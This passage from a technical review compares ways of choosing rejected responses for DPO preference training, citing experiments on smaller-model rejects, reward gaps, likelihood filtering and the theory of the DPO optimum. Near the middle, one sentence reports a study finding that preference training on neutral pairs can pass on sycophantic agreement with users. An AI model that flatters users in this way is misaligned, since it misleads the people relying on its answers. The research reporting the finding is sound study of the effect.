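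Huang and colleagues' theory gives a reason not to choose uncertain responses for rejection. They start from the same ideal model as DPO. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, the probability of every incorrect answer to a prompt should shrink by the same factor, so the amount each answer loses is proportional to the probability it started with. An error that is 40 times as common therefore accounts for 40 times as much of the mismatch between the model and its target. This formalizes the argument about "Sydney" and "Melbourne". They prove the result for a mismatch that combines two versions of Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions.

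This does not contradict the information argument, because outcome entropy measures how much we would learn about the reward from a label, while the mismatch measures how far the model's behaviour is from a target when the rewards are already known. A developer with a checker and a pool of wrong answers is closer to the second case.

*GIST* samples 16 responses per prompt at a temperature of 1 and 16 at 0.3. It takes four correct responses from those sampled at 1 and four incorrect ones from those sampled at 0.3, so the incorrect ones are mostly errors the model is likely to make. It then trains only on the less likely tokens of the correct responses and the more likely tokens of the incorrect ones. Across three small models and two training objectives, *GIST* did better than training on all the candidates in 29 of 30 comparisons. With a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on GSM8K, it also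 beat seven other selection methods, using 66.6% fewer training tokens than training on all the candidates for the same prompts.

We can learn less about rejected responses from these results than from the theory, because neither training objective lowers the probability of incorrect responses. The first, BOLT, raises the probability of every response it trains on, but gives an incorrect one only $e^{-1/\beta}$ times the weight of a correct one. With $\beta = 0.1$, as in these experiments, that is about 1/22,000 of the weight, so *GIST*'s choice of incorrect responses can hardly affect training with BOLT. The gains with BOLT almost certainly come from the choice of correct responses and tokens.

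The second objective is supervised fine-tuning, which gives correct and incorrect responses equal weight and so trains the model to imitate its own mistakes. Selecting likely tokens from incorrect responses may limit the harm, because the model already gives these tokens a high probability and training on them changes it very little. DPO would instead train the model to make the incorrect responses less likely, so the same selection rule could have quite different effects.

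## The case for unlikely or clearly worse rejected responses

DPO trains a model on the difference between two responses. A rejected response that is a near miss shares most of its content with the chosen one, so the model may learn little from the pair. Some researchers therefore prefer rejected responses that differ greatly from what the model already writes, or that are much worse than the chosen response. They don't recommend nonsense, because a model can learn to avoid nonsense without getting better at the task.

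"Unlikely" and "clearly worse" are separate properties, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

### Why a near miss can be a poor choice

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the largest number in a list, and the chosen response does this correctly. One wrong response returns the smallest number. Another, the near miss, returns the largest number but never anything below zero, so it fails only when every number is negative.

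*Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, by researchers at LinkedIn and several universities, uses this example in a simplified model of DPO. The model describes each response by two features, each with a trainable weight. The first feature is 1 if the response takes the maximum and −1 if it takes the minimum. The second is 1 if the response has the false lower limit of zero, and 0 otherwise. The chosen response is (1, 0), the response that takes the minimum is (−1, 0), and the near miss is (1, 1).

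DPO moves the weights in the direction of the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's features. Rejecting the minimum gives (2, 0), which strengthens the preference for taking the maximum. Rejecting the near miss gives (0, −1), which weakens the false limit but leaves the first feature's weight unchanged, because both responses take the maximum.

To compare rejected responses, the researchers define a transfer score:

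$$k(x,y) = \big\langle \hat{u},\ \bar{\phi}_0(x) - \phi(x,y) \big\rangle$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is the list of features of the rejected response $y$, and $\bar{\phi}_0(x)$ is the average feature list of the rejected responses it would replace. The unit vector $\hat{u}$ points in the direction in which a small change to the weights improves task performance fastest. The angle brackets denote a dot product. The score measures how much further the first training step moves the model toward better performance if $y$ replaces the comparison response. In a real network, the features are the gradient of the response's log-probability.

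In the example, suppose we use unrelated text with features (0, 0) as the comparison. If learning to take the maximum would improve the model most, $\hat{u}$ might be (0.8, −0.6). The minimum then scores 0.8 and the near miss −0.2, so the near miss is a worse choice than unrelated text, which scores 0. If unlearning the false limit would improve the model most, $\hat{u}$ might be (0.28, −0.96), and the near miss scores 0.68 while the minimum scores 0.28.

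So the formula favours a near miss when that mistake is the model's main problem, consistent with the argument about "Sydney" and "Melbourne", and does not favour distant responses in general. The researchers could not observe the score directly, and their guarantee that a higher average score improves performance holds only for short training with small steps, so the case for unlikely responses depends on their experiments.

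### Rejected responses from smaller models

The experiments are about preference distillation, in which a student model learns from a stronger teacher. The student first trains on the teacher's responses, then goes through DPO. The chosen response in DPO comes from the teacher, and the rejected one is usually the student's own wrong response. The researchers tested whether wrong responses from a smaller model would work better as rejected responses.

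The students were Qwen 2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. For the coding experiments, GPT-4o wrote the correct programs, and DPO used 24,248 prompts that the student had not seen in the first stage. For each student, only the source of the rejected programs varied. Every rejected program failed at least one test. The student's own programs came from either the original model or the distilled model, which was also the reference policy.

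The figures are percentages of correct programs, averaged over four samples for each of 5,000 new problems. "Chosen only" means the student kept training on GPT-4o's programs without any rejected ones.

| Student | Before DPO | Chosen only | Own, distilled model | Own, original model | Smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.6 | 56.3 | 52.7 | 54.6 | 57.4 to 58.5 |
| 14B | 60.2 | 60.9 | 58.2 | 59.6 | 61.6 to 62.6 |
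| 32B | 62.9 | 64.5 | 63.1 | 63.9 | 64.7 to 65.5 |
| 72B | 65.2 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 65.9 | 66.7 to 67.5 |

The last column covers 18 combinations of a student and a smaller Qwen model. In all of them, rejecting the smaller model's programs worked better than rejecting either kind of the student's own programs. For the three smaller students, rejecting their own programs was worse than using no rejected programs. Rejecting programs from Llama models also worked better than rejecting the students' own in all nine coding comparisons, so the effect isn't limited to one model family.

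The advantage is much smaller when the model always picks its most likely token instead of sampling. Without sampling, the 72B student scored between 68.1% and 68.6% when trained to reject smaller models' programs, and 68.0% and 68.3% when trained to reject its own. The 14B student scored 63.3% without sampling and 58.2% with sampling when trained to reject the distilled model's programs, compared with 64.3% and 62.6% when trained to reject a 3B model's programs. Rejecting its own typical output seems to have made the student less consistent across samples, while harming its most likely answer less.

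Results outside the main test are also weaker. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the 14B student scored 83.2% with a 3B model's errors and 81.3% with those of the original 14B model. But the 72B student scored between 91.5% and 91.7% with errors from three of the four smaller Qwen models, just below the 91.8% it reached with its own. On four other coding benchmarks, the 32B student did worse on average with programs from two of the five smaller sources than with the original model's programs.

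A mixture test gives better evidence that the source itself causes the difference. For the 14B student, the researchers randomly assigned each prompt a rejected program from either the original 14B model or a 1B Llama model:

| Share from the 1B model | Correct programs (%) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 59.73 |
| 25% | 61.58 |
| 50% | 62.04 |
| 75% | 62.67 |
| 100% | 63.28 |

Accuracy rises at every step. It followed the same pattern with a 3B Qwen model as the source, rising from 59.58% to 62.63%. The average transfer score in the simplified model changes linearly with the share, but actual accuracy does not, since about half of the gain came from replacing the first quarter of the programs.

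### Gibberish, reassigned prompts and shuffled tokens

If only distance from the student's own output mattered, random text would be an excellent rejected response. The researchers tested this with gibberish of the same length. They also tried two intermediate steps, using the smaller model that had worked best for each student.

In the reassigned version, each rejected program came from another prompt. The researchers renamed its main function to fit the new prompt and kept the program only if it failed the new prompt's tests. In the shuffled version, they also put the program's tokens in random order, so it had the vocabulary of code but didn't work.

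| Student | Chosen only | Gibberish | Shuffled | Reassigned | Matching prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.30 | 57.37 | 57.90 | 58.65 | 58.53 |
| 14B | 60.89 | 60.92 | 61.65 | 61.97 | 62.63 |
| 32B | 64.50 | 64.52 | 65.20 | 65.25 | 65.53 |
| 72B | 65.00 | 65.24 | 65.69 | 66.36 | 67.53 |

Using gibberish as the rejected response barely helped the three larger students, even though DPO lowered its probability more than that of the real programs. Again, a large DPO margin did not lead to better answers. A rejected response apparently needs some connection to the task to be useful.

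The connection can be quite loose. Using programs from the wrong prompt as rejected responses preserved more than half of the gain over training on chosen responses alone, and all of it for the 7B student. This is hard to explain if DPO works mainly by teaching the student to avoid particular mistakes on particular problems. Even shuffled tokens beat gibberish for every student, by 0.45 to 0.73 points.

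Style might explain part of the gain. GPT-4o wrote all the chosen programs and small Qwen models wrote the rejected ones, so any difference in their typical code would help DPO move the student further toward GPT-4o's way of writing. That would continue the distillation rather than teach the student about errors. The gap between reassigned and matching programs, which reaches 1.17 points for the 72B student, is better evidence that the student learns something extra from errors on the same problem.

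### Picking the less likely of eight wrong programs

The smaller models' programs were mostly less likely under the reference policy than the student's own. For each student, likelihood and accuracy were negatively correlated across sources, with correlations between −0.75 and −0.97. But each correlation is based on only five to eight sources, which also differ in size and in the errors they make.

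The researchers therefore ran a test that held the source fixed. For each prompt, a source model wrote eight candidates, and the 14B student's reference policy scored each one by log-probability per token. The researchers drew one wrong program with weights that favoured low likelihood, one with weights that favoured high likelihood, and one at random. They kept a prompt only if all three programs ran to completion, passed the same fraction of the tests and differed in length by at most 32 tokens. This left the same 20,136 prompts for every source and rule.

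The last column gives the mean surprisal of the unlikely and the likely picks.

| Source | Unlikely picks | Random picks | Likely picks | Mean surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 63.34 | 63.08 | 62.75 | 0.69 and 0.36 |
| 1.5B | 63.14 | 62.39 | 61.88 | 0.49 and 0.24 |
| 3B | 63.12 | 62.86 | 62.66 | 0.49 and 0.26 |
| 7B | 62.10 | 62.07 | 61.47 | 0.32 and 0.18 |
| 14B (original model) | 59.91 | 59.42 | 59.46 | 0.36 and 0.19 |

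This is the closest so far to a direct test of whether to reject the errors that a model gives high probability. The unlikely picks did better for every source. The programs passed equally many tests and had similar lengths, so neither the number of failures nor length explains the result. But the differences are only 0.45 to 1.26 points, and each figure is a single value with no spread across training runs. For the 7B source, unlikely picks beat random ones by only 0.03 points.

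The model that wrote the rejected programs had a larger effect than how likely the programs were. Likely programs from the 7B model gave 61.47%, while unlikely programs from the original 14B model gave 59.91%, despite having twice the mean surprisal. If smaller models worked better mainly because their programs were less likely, the unlikely 14B programs should have given the higher score.

The researchers looked for other explanations. If responses are exact samples from the reference policy, the average gradient of their log-probabilities is zero, so pushing them down has no average effect at the first step, although keeping only wrong samples restores some of it. Measurements on the 14B student partly fit this account. The size of the average gradient was 1.56 for the distilled model's own programs and between 2.12 and 3.15 for those of smaller Qwen models. But it was 2.28 for the original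 14B model's programs, even though these worked worse than the programs of any smaller model. Margins, changes in the chosen responses' probability and a version of DPO that rebalances the pushes on chosen and rejected responses didn't reproduce the ranking of the models' programs either.

"Unlikely" is also relative here. A mean surprisal of 0.49 corresponds to a perplexity of 1.6, and 0.24 to a perplexity of 1.3, so the reference policy predicted both sets of programs well. In the invented pool, these values would lie between B, the most confident error, and C. The test does not support choosing a response like D, with a mean surprisal of 2.5, as the rejected one. Pushing down a very unlikely response can cause the squeezing effect, and *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) is designed to weaken the push on such responses.

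The earlier distillation stage makes the result harder to apply elsewhere. It had just trained the reference policy to write like GPT-4o, which also wrote the chosen programs. A wrong program with a low likelihood was therefore probably also less similar to the chosen one, and the test can't separate the two properties. When the model being trained writes both responses, a less likely error may not differ more from the chosen response.

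The researchers ran the selection test only on code and only with the 14B student. They also selected by likelihood rather than entropy, and the two can differ, as they do for E in the invented pool.

### How much worse the rejected response should be

Other researchers use smaller models to write rejected responses because these responses are usually worse, whatever their likelihood. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a pair can improve a model even if the model could already write something better than the chosen response. They attribute the improvement to the difference in quality between the two responses, which they call the delta.

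An experiment on formatting shows the idea in an extreme form. A 3B Llama model wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per response. Fine-tuning it on responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. But DPO, with three headings in the chosen responses and two in the rejected ones, moved the model in the direction of that difference, far beyond either response. The average rose to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading.

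In their main experiment, Geng and colleagues trained an 8B Tülu 3 model using a 3B Qwen model's responses as chosen and a 1.5B Qwen model's as rejected. The Tülu model's average score over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much stronger models and GPT-4o's judgements, gave 63.0.

To see how large the difference has to be, they made 21 datasets from all pairs of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. The trained model improved as the average rating gap grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. This supports choosing a clearly worse response as the rejected one, but not searching for the worst one available.

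Two datasets that paired chosen responses from a 72B model with rejected responses from a 32B or 14B model made the Tülu model worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that the rejected responses were so much better than the Tülu model's own that DPO trained it out of good behaviour. If so, a response can be too good to use as the rejected one even when the chosen response is better.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a similar problem in a production pipeline. The models that wrote the candidates had all become so good that the chosen and rejected responses no longer differed enough. The developers deliberately lowered the quality of the rejected responses, and the new pairs clearly outperformed the previous generation's preference data.

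The benefit may depend on what the developer measures. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *Decomposing the Delta*) trained an 8B model on mathematics problems. They always took the rejected responses from a 3B model and used increasingly capable models for the chosen ones. Results on mathematics hardly changed, while results on science and coding improved steadily. The quality gap widened because the chosen responses improved, so this doesn't show that worse rejected responses would have had the same effect.

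A wide gap between the models that write the chosen and rejected responses does not by itself ensure a large improvement. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), a 1.5B Qwen 2 model gained only 0.17 points on average over seven benchmarks when trained on pairs with chosen responses from a 32B Qwen 3 model and rejected responses from a 0.6B one. It gained 3.18 points when trained on an existing mixed preference dataset.

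DPO can also learn differences unrelated to quality when the two responses always come from the same two models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that training on pairs about neutral subjects can pass on a tendency to agree with users. Its tests include pairs in which the chosen response comes from a large Qwen model and the rejected response from a small one.

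### Why the lowest reward stops working in large pools

A developer who wants a clearly worse response can also take one from the model's own samples. The usual rule is to pick the sample with the lowest reward, which is more extreme in a larger pool. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the lowest reward is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean in a pool of 5 samples, about 2.7 in a pool of 200, and about 3.0 in a pool of 400.

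Xiao and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned 8B Llama 3 model on pairs of the highest- and lowest-reward responses, varying how many responses they sampled per prompt. The model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 45.2% with 5 samples to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

The highest reward also becomes more extreme in a larger pool, so this trend alone doesn't show that the rejected response was at fault. A second experiment does. With 400 samples, they kept the highest-reward response as chosen and varied only the rejected one:

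| Reward of the rejected response | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Lowest in the pool | 42.0 |
| Mean minus 2 standard deviations | 49.1 |
| Mean minus 1 | 48.3 |
| Mean | 48.2 |
| Mean plus 1 | 42.3 |
| Mean plus 2 | 28.4 |

Choosing a rejected response two standard deviations below the mean reward, instead of the one with the lowest reward, added 7.1 points. In a larger experiment with 200 samples, four models were trained on all 21 pairs of seven reward levels. Pairing a chosen response two standard deviations above the mean with a rejected one two below it worked best in most cases.

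Xiao and colleagues call the position at minus two crucial, but a broader range seems to work, judging by their table. A rejected response of average quality did only 0.9 points worse. The position mattered more when the chosen response was at plus two instead of at the maximum. In that case, the win rate was 50.7% with the rejected response at minus two and 46.8% with it at the mean. Most clearly, the very worst rejected responses and those nearly as good as the chosen one both did badly.

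One explanation for the problem with the worst responses is saturation. As the reward gap grows, the term $\log \sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))$ flattens and gives a weaker training signal. However, DPO's training signal depends on its own margin, which starts at zero for every pair, rather than on the reward gap.

The argument can still work indirectly if the model learns to separate extreme pairs quickly, because their weights then shrink early in training. The training curves are consistent with this. Training on pairs of the highest- and lowest-reward responses gave the lowest loss of six datasets but a worse win rate than several of the others, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as overfitting. The lowest-scoring responses may also be abnormal, such as broken or repetitive text. The model could learn to avoid these without improving its normal answers, much as the student models in the distillation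 experiments gained little from rejecting gibberish.

Xiao and colleagues also tried choosing the rejected response whose reward was nearest to three or four standard deviations below the mean, and found about the same results as with the lowest reward. This adds little, because a pool of 200 normally distributed rewards rarely contains anything that low, so the nearest response would usually be the lowest one.

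They recommend using the lowest-scoring of five random samples as the rejected response and the best of the whole pool as the chosen one. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for a response two standard deviations below the mean, although under a normal distribution it is closer to one. The method still worked, with all four models improving as the pool grew from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop in one between 100 and 200.

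The size of the gain depends on the baseline. The 49.1% in the table is 3.9 points above Xiao and colleagues' own result with five samples, but 0.9 points above the 48.2% that Meng and colleagues had earlier reported for DPO with five samples on the same model.

For training reward models on such pairs, *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, 2026) recommends choosing a distribution of candidates that concentrates on the region between the responses the model will have to compare in use. Those responses are unlikely to include extremely bad ones.

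### Selecting pairs by the gap in probability

Diwan, Ergen and colleagues use likelihood to find pairs with a clear difference. In *Clear Preferences Leave Traces* (2025), they keep a pair only if

$$\left| \frac{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|} \right| \ge \delta$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\delta$ is a threshold. The difference between the two mean surprisals must be large, but it doesn't matter which response is more likely.

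They applied this to UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 pairs with quality scores from GPT-4. As the threshold rose, the pairs above it had larger gaps in GPT-4's scores. The reference policy could therefore help find pairs with a clear difference in quality, even when it gave the worse response the higher probability.

Filtering improved the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10:

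| Model | All pairs | Best filtered result | Share of pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 6.96 | 7.13 | 70% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.40 | 7.80 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.74 | 7.88 | 57% |

Diwan and colleagues compared the filtered data with the full dataset, but not with random subsets of the same size. For Llama 3, training on less than a third of the data might have helped regardless of which pairs they kept. The gains for Mistral almost disappeared at higher thresholds. A difference of 0.14 or 0.17 is also weak evidence when the test has 80 questions and a language model grades the answers.

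The published thresholds may be on a different scale from the formula. Under the formula, a gap of at least 2 means that one response has at least 7.4 times the perplexity of the other, and it would be surprising if 31% of ordinary pairs differed that much.

Because the rule uses the absolute gap in mean surprisal, it can select either a very unlikely or a very likely rejected response. Suppose the chosen response A in the invented pool has 60 tokens, which gives it a mean surprisal of 0.5. The gaps are then 0.3 for B, 0.4 for C, 2.0 for D and 1.0 for E, so the rule selects D. If another model wrote the chosen response and its mean surprisal is 2.5, the gap is 2.3 for B and zero for D, so the rule now favours B, the most confident error. The results therefore support choosing a rejected response whose mean surprisal differs clearly from that of the chosen response, but not choosing unlikely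 responses in particular.

### Where the evidence conflicts with the case for hard negatives

Much of the apparent conflict comes from different meanings of "hard". Xiao and colleagues' results are strong evidence against rejected responses that are hard by reward, meaning close in reward to the chosen response, since these gave their worst result by far. Melikidze and colleagues found the same with near-ties. But neither result is evidence against using confident errors. Xiao and colleagues sampled all their candidates from the model they were training, so the model had generated even the responses whose rewards were two standard deviations below the mean.

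The distillation experiments support part of each view about similarity. Gibberish fails as a rejected response, and wrong programs for the same problem usually work best, so some similarity to the chosen response helps. Jin and colleagues found the same ranking on GSM8K.

Results conflict on whether likely or unlikely errors make better rejected responses. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, wrong answers sampled at a temperature of 0.7 worked better than those sampled at 1, which suggests that likely errors are more useful. But in the selection test with eight candidates, the less likely errors did better. The two experiments used different tasks, and their chosen responses came from the trained model in one and GPT-4o in the other. The selection test was better controlled because it used the same prompts for every rule and matched the programs on tests passed and length.

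Length may explain why the argument about "Sydney" and "Melbourne" doesn't carry over to this test. A model can give the short answer "Sydney" repeatedly, but the 1.5B model's programs averaged about 260 tokens. A program of that length has a probability of about $10^{-27}$ at a mean surprisal of 0.24, and about $10^{-55}$ at 0.49. The student would practically never write either program again, so making one less likely has no direct benefit. Any benefit must come from the effect on other programs with some of the same features, which the transfer score is meant to describe.

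Rejecting the most common error is still reasonable for short factual answers. For its DPO baseline, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) samples 16 answers per question and rejects the most frequent wrong one. For a long program, likelihood per token is a poor guide to how common a mistake is. A model can make the same off-by-one error in thousands of differently written programs, so a rule that picks the less likely program as the rejected response may still pick one with that error.

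## The case that the choice of rejected response matters little

In the test with eight wrong programs per prompt, rejecting an unlikely program instead of a likely one raised accuracy by about one point at most, which may not be worth the effort. Once DPO has a rejected response that is clearly worse than the chosen one, a developer might gain more by finding better chosen responses. Picking a wrong answer at random also requires no scoring, and over many prompts it covers mistakes that a scoring rule might repeatedly leave out.

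### Changing one side of the pair at a time

The most direct evidence for this view comes from *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, which varies the quality of chosen and rejected responses separately. The researchers trained an 8B Tülu 3 model on prompts from the public datasets UltraFeedback (41,633 prompts) and Open Assistant 2 (4,603). A 27B reward model sorted the five responses to each prompt into the tiers "best", "high", "medium", "low" and "worst". The results are averages over three runs.

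The table gives the UltraFeedback results. The pairs in the last three columns list the chosen tier first. MMLU tests knowledge, IFEval tests instruction following, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

| Benchmark | Before DPO | Best, worst | Best, high | Low, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.7 | 36.5 | 33.6 | 25.8 |
| MMLU | 62.1 | 64.8 | 62.5 | 61.4 |
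| IFEval | 74.3 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 62.2 | 58.7 | 56.1 |
| GSM8K | 76.8 | 80.4 | 79.0 | 79.3 |

Moving the chosen response down three tiers lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 10.7 points, while moving the rejected response up three tiers lowered it by only 2.9. On Open Assistant 2, the drops were 5.7 and 1.3 points.

The difference is less clear on the other benchmarks. On IFEval and GSM8K, changing the rejected response did slightly more damage than changing the chosen one. The researchers also report no steady trend as the rejected responses improve, which is true for Open Assistant 2. On UltraFeedback, however, the scores for AlpacaEval 2, MMLU and IFEval fall at every step.

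A second experiment varied the quality of the chosen responses and the reward gap separately. When the researchers kept the same chosen responses and widened the average gap from 1.92 to 3.54, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose by 1.4 points. With a weaker set of chosen responses, widening the gap from 1.34 to 4.51 added 0.8 points. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap roughly constant added 8.7 points when the gap was large and 7.1 when it was small. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Khaki and colleagues, who used the best of several samples as the chosen response and got similar results whether they rejected the worst sample or a random one.

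This is good evidence that the chosen response matters more for AlpacaEval 2. It is much weaker evidence about uncertainty, because the tiers rank responses by reward and the researchers did not vary how likely the rejected response was under the Tülu model.

Another of their results suggests that the source of the rejected response can matter more than its reward. They generated rejected responses with the model being trained and mixed them into the data. With a 10% share of these responses, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, although the average reward of the chosen responses stayed the same. That gain is larger than any they got by changing the rejected tier. However, TruthfulQA fell from 58.6% to 56.7%.

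The claim also needs a minimum reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses, because pairs with nearly equal rewards gave poor results both for Xiao and colleagues and in ActiveUltraFeedback, even when the chosen responses were excellent. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* acknowledges that DPO learns little from two nearly identical distributions. The defensible claim is that the choice of rejected response matters little once that response is bad enough.

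### How the rejected responses enter the DPO optimum

The theory behind these experiments treats the data as two distributions. Let $\pi_w(y)$ be the share of chosen responses that are $y$, and $\pi_l(y)$ the share of rejected ones, with the two drawn independently. Among pairs that contain $y$ and another response $z$, the odds that $y$ is the chosen one are

$$\frac{\pi_w(y)\,\pi_l(z)}{\pi_w(z)\,\pi_l(y)}$$

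DPO fits its margin to the logarithm of these odds. With unlimited data and a model that can represent any distribution, the result is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The researchers point out that two very different rejected distributions can lead to nearly the same model if they differ only where $\pi_w$ is small. Suppose the reference policy answers the question about Australia's capital with Canberra 50% of the time, Sydney 40% and Melbourne 10%. An imperfect grader's chosen answers are 98% Canberra, 1% Sydney and 1% Melbourne. If the rejected answers are 2% Canberra, 78% Sydney and 20% Melbourne, then with $\beta = 1$ the trained model answers "Canberra" more than 99.9% of the time. It still does so if Sydney's and Melbourne's shares of the rejected answers are swapped.

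The result in this example no longer holds if a selection rule almost never rejects Sydney. If Sydney makes up 0.01% of the rejected answers and 1% of the chosen ones, it looks like a good answer, and the trained model gives it 62% of the time. If a perfect checker keeps Sydney out of the chosen answers altogether, any nonzero share among the rejected ones drives its probability to zero in the limit. Under the formula, a developer can therefore vary widely how often each mistake is rejected, as long as the rejected answers include the common mistakes.

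Doubling $\pi_w(y)$ has the same effect in the formula as halving $\pi_l(y)$, so the formula alone does not imply that chosen responses matter more. That claim depends on an assumption about where realistic rejected distributions differ, and the experiments have to support that assumption.

The researchers also infer that the chosen responses limit how good the trained model can be, but DPO can go well beyond the chosen data. The formula reduces to $\pi_w$ if $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference policy. At $\beta = 0.1$, however, the exponent is 10. If the reference policy gives each of two responses half the time and the chosen data contain them in a ratio of 60 to 40, the trained model gives the first one 98% of the time. Geng and colleagues' model also went well beyond its chosen data when it learned to turn nearly every word into a heading.

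### When random rejected responses cancel out

Another result in the paper concerns online training in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current model supplies a new rejected response each time. The gradients of a model's own random samples average out to zero, as noted earlier, so pushing them down has almost no effect while all pairs have nearly the same weight. For small $\beta$, the gradient of the DPO loss is approximately

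$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

The first term is the loss for ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses. The second is a weak penalty for moving away from the reference policy, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

The researchers found that fine-tuning on the same chosen responses, without the rejected ones, gave nearly all of the improvement that this form of DPO did. On UltraFeedback, fine-tuning raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 12.7% to 35.8%, while online DPO raised it to 37.6%. Across the other four benchmarks, the two methods differed by less than one point.

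Yet in the earlier table, models trained on the same group of chosen responses, with the worst tier as rejected, did better than online DPO on four of the five benchmarks. On three of them the differences were about three or four points, which is hard to call negligible: 64.8% against 62.0% on MMLU, 77.4% against 74.5% on IFEval, and 62.2% against 58.0% on TruthfulQA.

The cancellation also requires the rejected responses to include the model's correct answers. If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, and a checker removes the correct answers from the rejected side, then at the first step

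$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{wrong}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big] = -\frac{p}{1-p}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{right}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big]$$

Pushing down a random wrong answer therefore has the same average effect as pushing up the model's own correct answers, scaled by $p/(1-p)$. This factor is 4 for a prompt that the model gets right 80% of the time, and 0.25 for one that it gets right 20% of the time. Choosing wrong answers by confidence instead of at random changes the average effect, and the theorem does not cover that case.

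### When sampling cannot change the result

A more general argument for indifference comes from *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), which proves that DPO's optimum does not depend on how often each response is sampled if preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model exactly. It also proves that the optimum does depend on sampling if preferences don't follow such a model.

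Let $\mu_j$ be the probability of sampling response $j$, $P_{ij}$ the true probability that $i$ beats $j$, and $s_i$ the reward that DPO implies for $i$. At the optimum, every response $i$ satisfies

$$\sum_j \mu_j\,\big[P_{ij} - \sigma(s_i - s_j)\big] = 0$$

If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, there are true rewards $r$ for which $P_{ij} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$. Setting $s = r$ makes every bracket zero, so the weights $\mu_j$ have no effect. Otherwise, some brackets must be nonzero, and the weights determine how these errors balance.

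Cyclic preferences show how large the effect can be. Suppose labellers prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. If the developer samples all three equally often, the optimum gives them equal rewards. If nearly all samples are A or B, A gets the highest reward, followed by C and then B. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that gives each response probability 1/3, the trained model then writes A about 98.6% of the time. Sampling mostly B and C instead would make it write B just as often, and more data would not remove the difference.

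Chen and colleagues looked for cycles in HelpSteer, a dataset of responses with separate human scores for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. They formed 7,497 sets of four responses and compared each pair within a set on a randomly chosen quality. Only 118 sets contained a cycle, even though this procedure makes cycles more likely. But preferences can violate Bradley-Terry without a cycle. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, then under the model A must beat C 84.5% of the time. With any other figure, the optimum depends on how pairs are sampled.

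The theorem assumes that every response has some chance of being sampled and that the preference probabilities are known exactly, which would take unlimited data. It also assumes that both responses in a pair come from the same distribution and that the trained model can give each response any probability. In practice, a developer has a few long responses per prompt and trains on them once or twice. Even if two sampling rules have the same optimum, one may need far fewer comparisons to get near it, as in Zhao and Jun's example with 10,000 and 200 labels.

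The coverage assumption fails most obviously. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* includes a theorem that training cannot change the probability of a response that never appears in the data. That could hold only if training adjusted each response's probability separately. A real network shares its parameters across responses, which is why students could learn from rejected programs written for other prompts. The choice of rejected response therefore matters partly because it affects the probabilities of responses that no one sampled.

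### An optimal distribution for a given target

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, reach a conclusion that sounds like the opposite. They assume that the chosen responses come from the reference policy and derive one ideal distribution for the rejected ones. For a target policy $\pi^*$, it is

$$\pi_l(y) \propto \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\beta}}{\pi^*(y)^{\beta}}$$

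This also follows from the formula for the DPO optimum if we set $\pi_w = \pi_{\text{ref}}$ and solve for the $\pi_l$ that produces $\pi^*$. One paper uses this relationship to predict the model from the data, and the other uses it to work out the data needed to produce a given model.

The main difference from Chen and colleagues' theorem is where the labels come from. In that theorem, someone compares the two responses, so the label carries information about quality however often the pair occurs. Won and colleagues label a response "rejected" because it came from $\pi_l$, whatever its quality. The data then contain information about preferences only in how often each response appears as chosen and as rejected, so changing the rejected distribution changes the preferences that the data represent.

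In the Canberra example, suppose the target is 90% Canberra, 8% Sydney and 2% Melbourne. The ideal rejected distributions are:

| Answer | Reference policy | Target | Ideal rejected share, $\beta = 1$ | Ideal rejected share, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 50% | 90% | 10% | 44.5% |
| Sydney | 40% | 8% | 72% | 44.4% |
| Melbourne | 10% | 2% | 18% | 11.1% |

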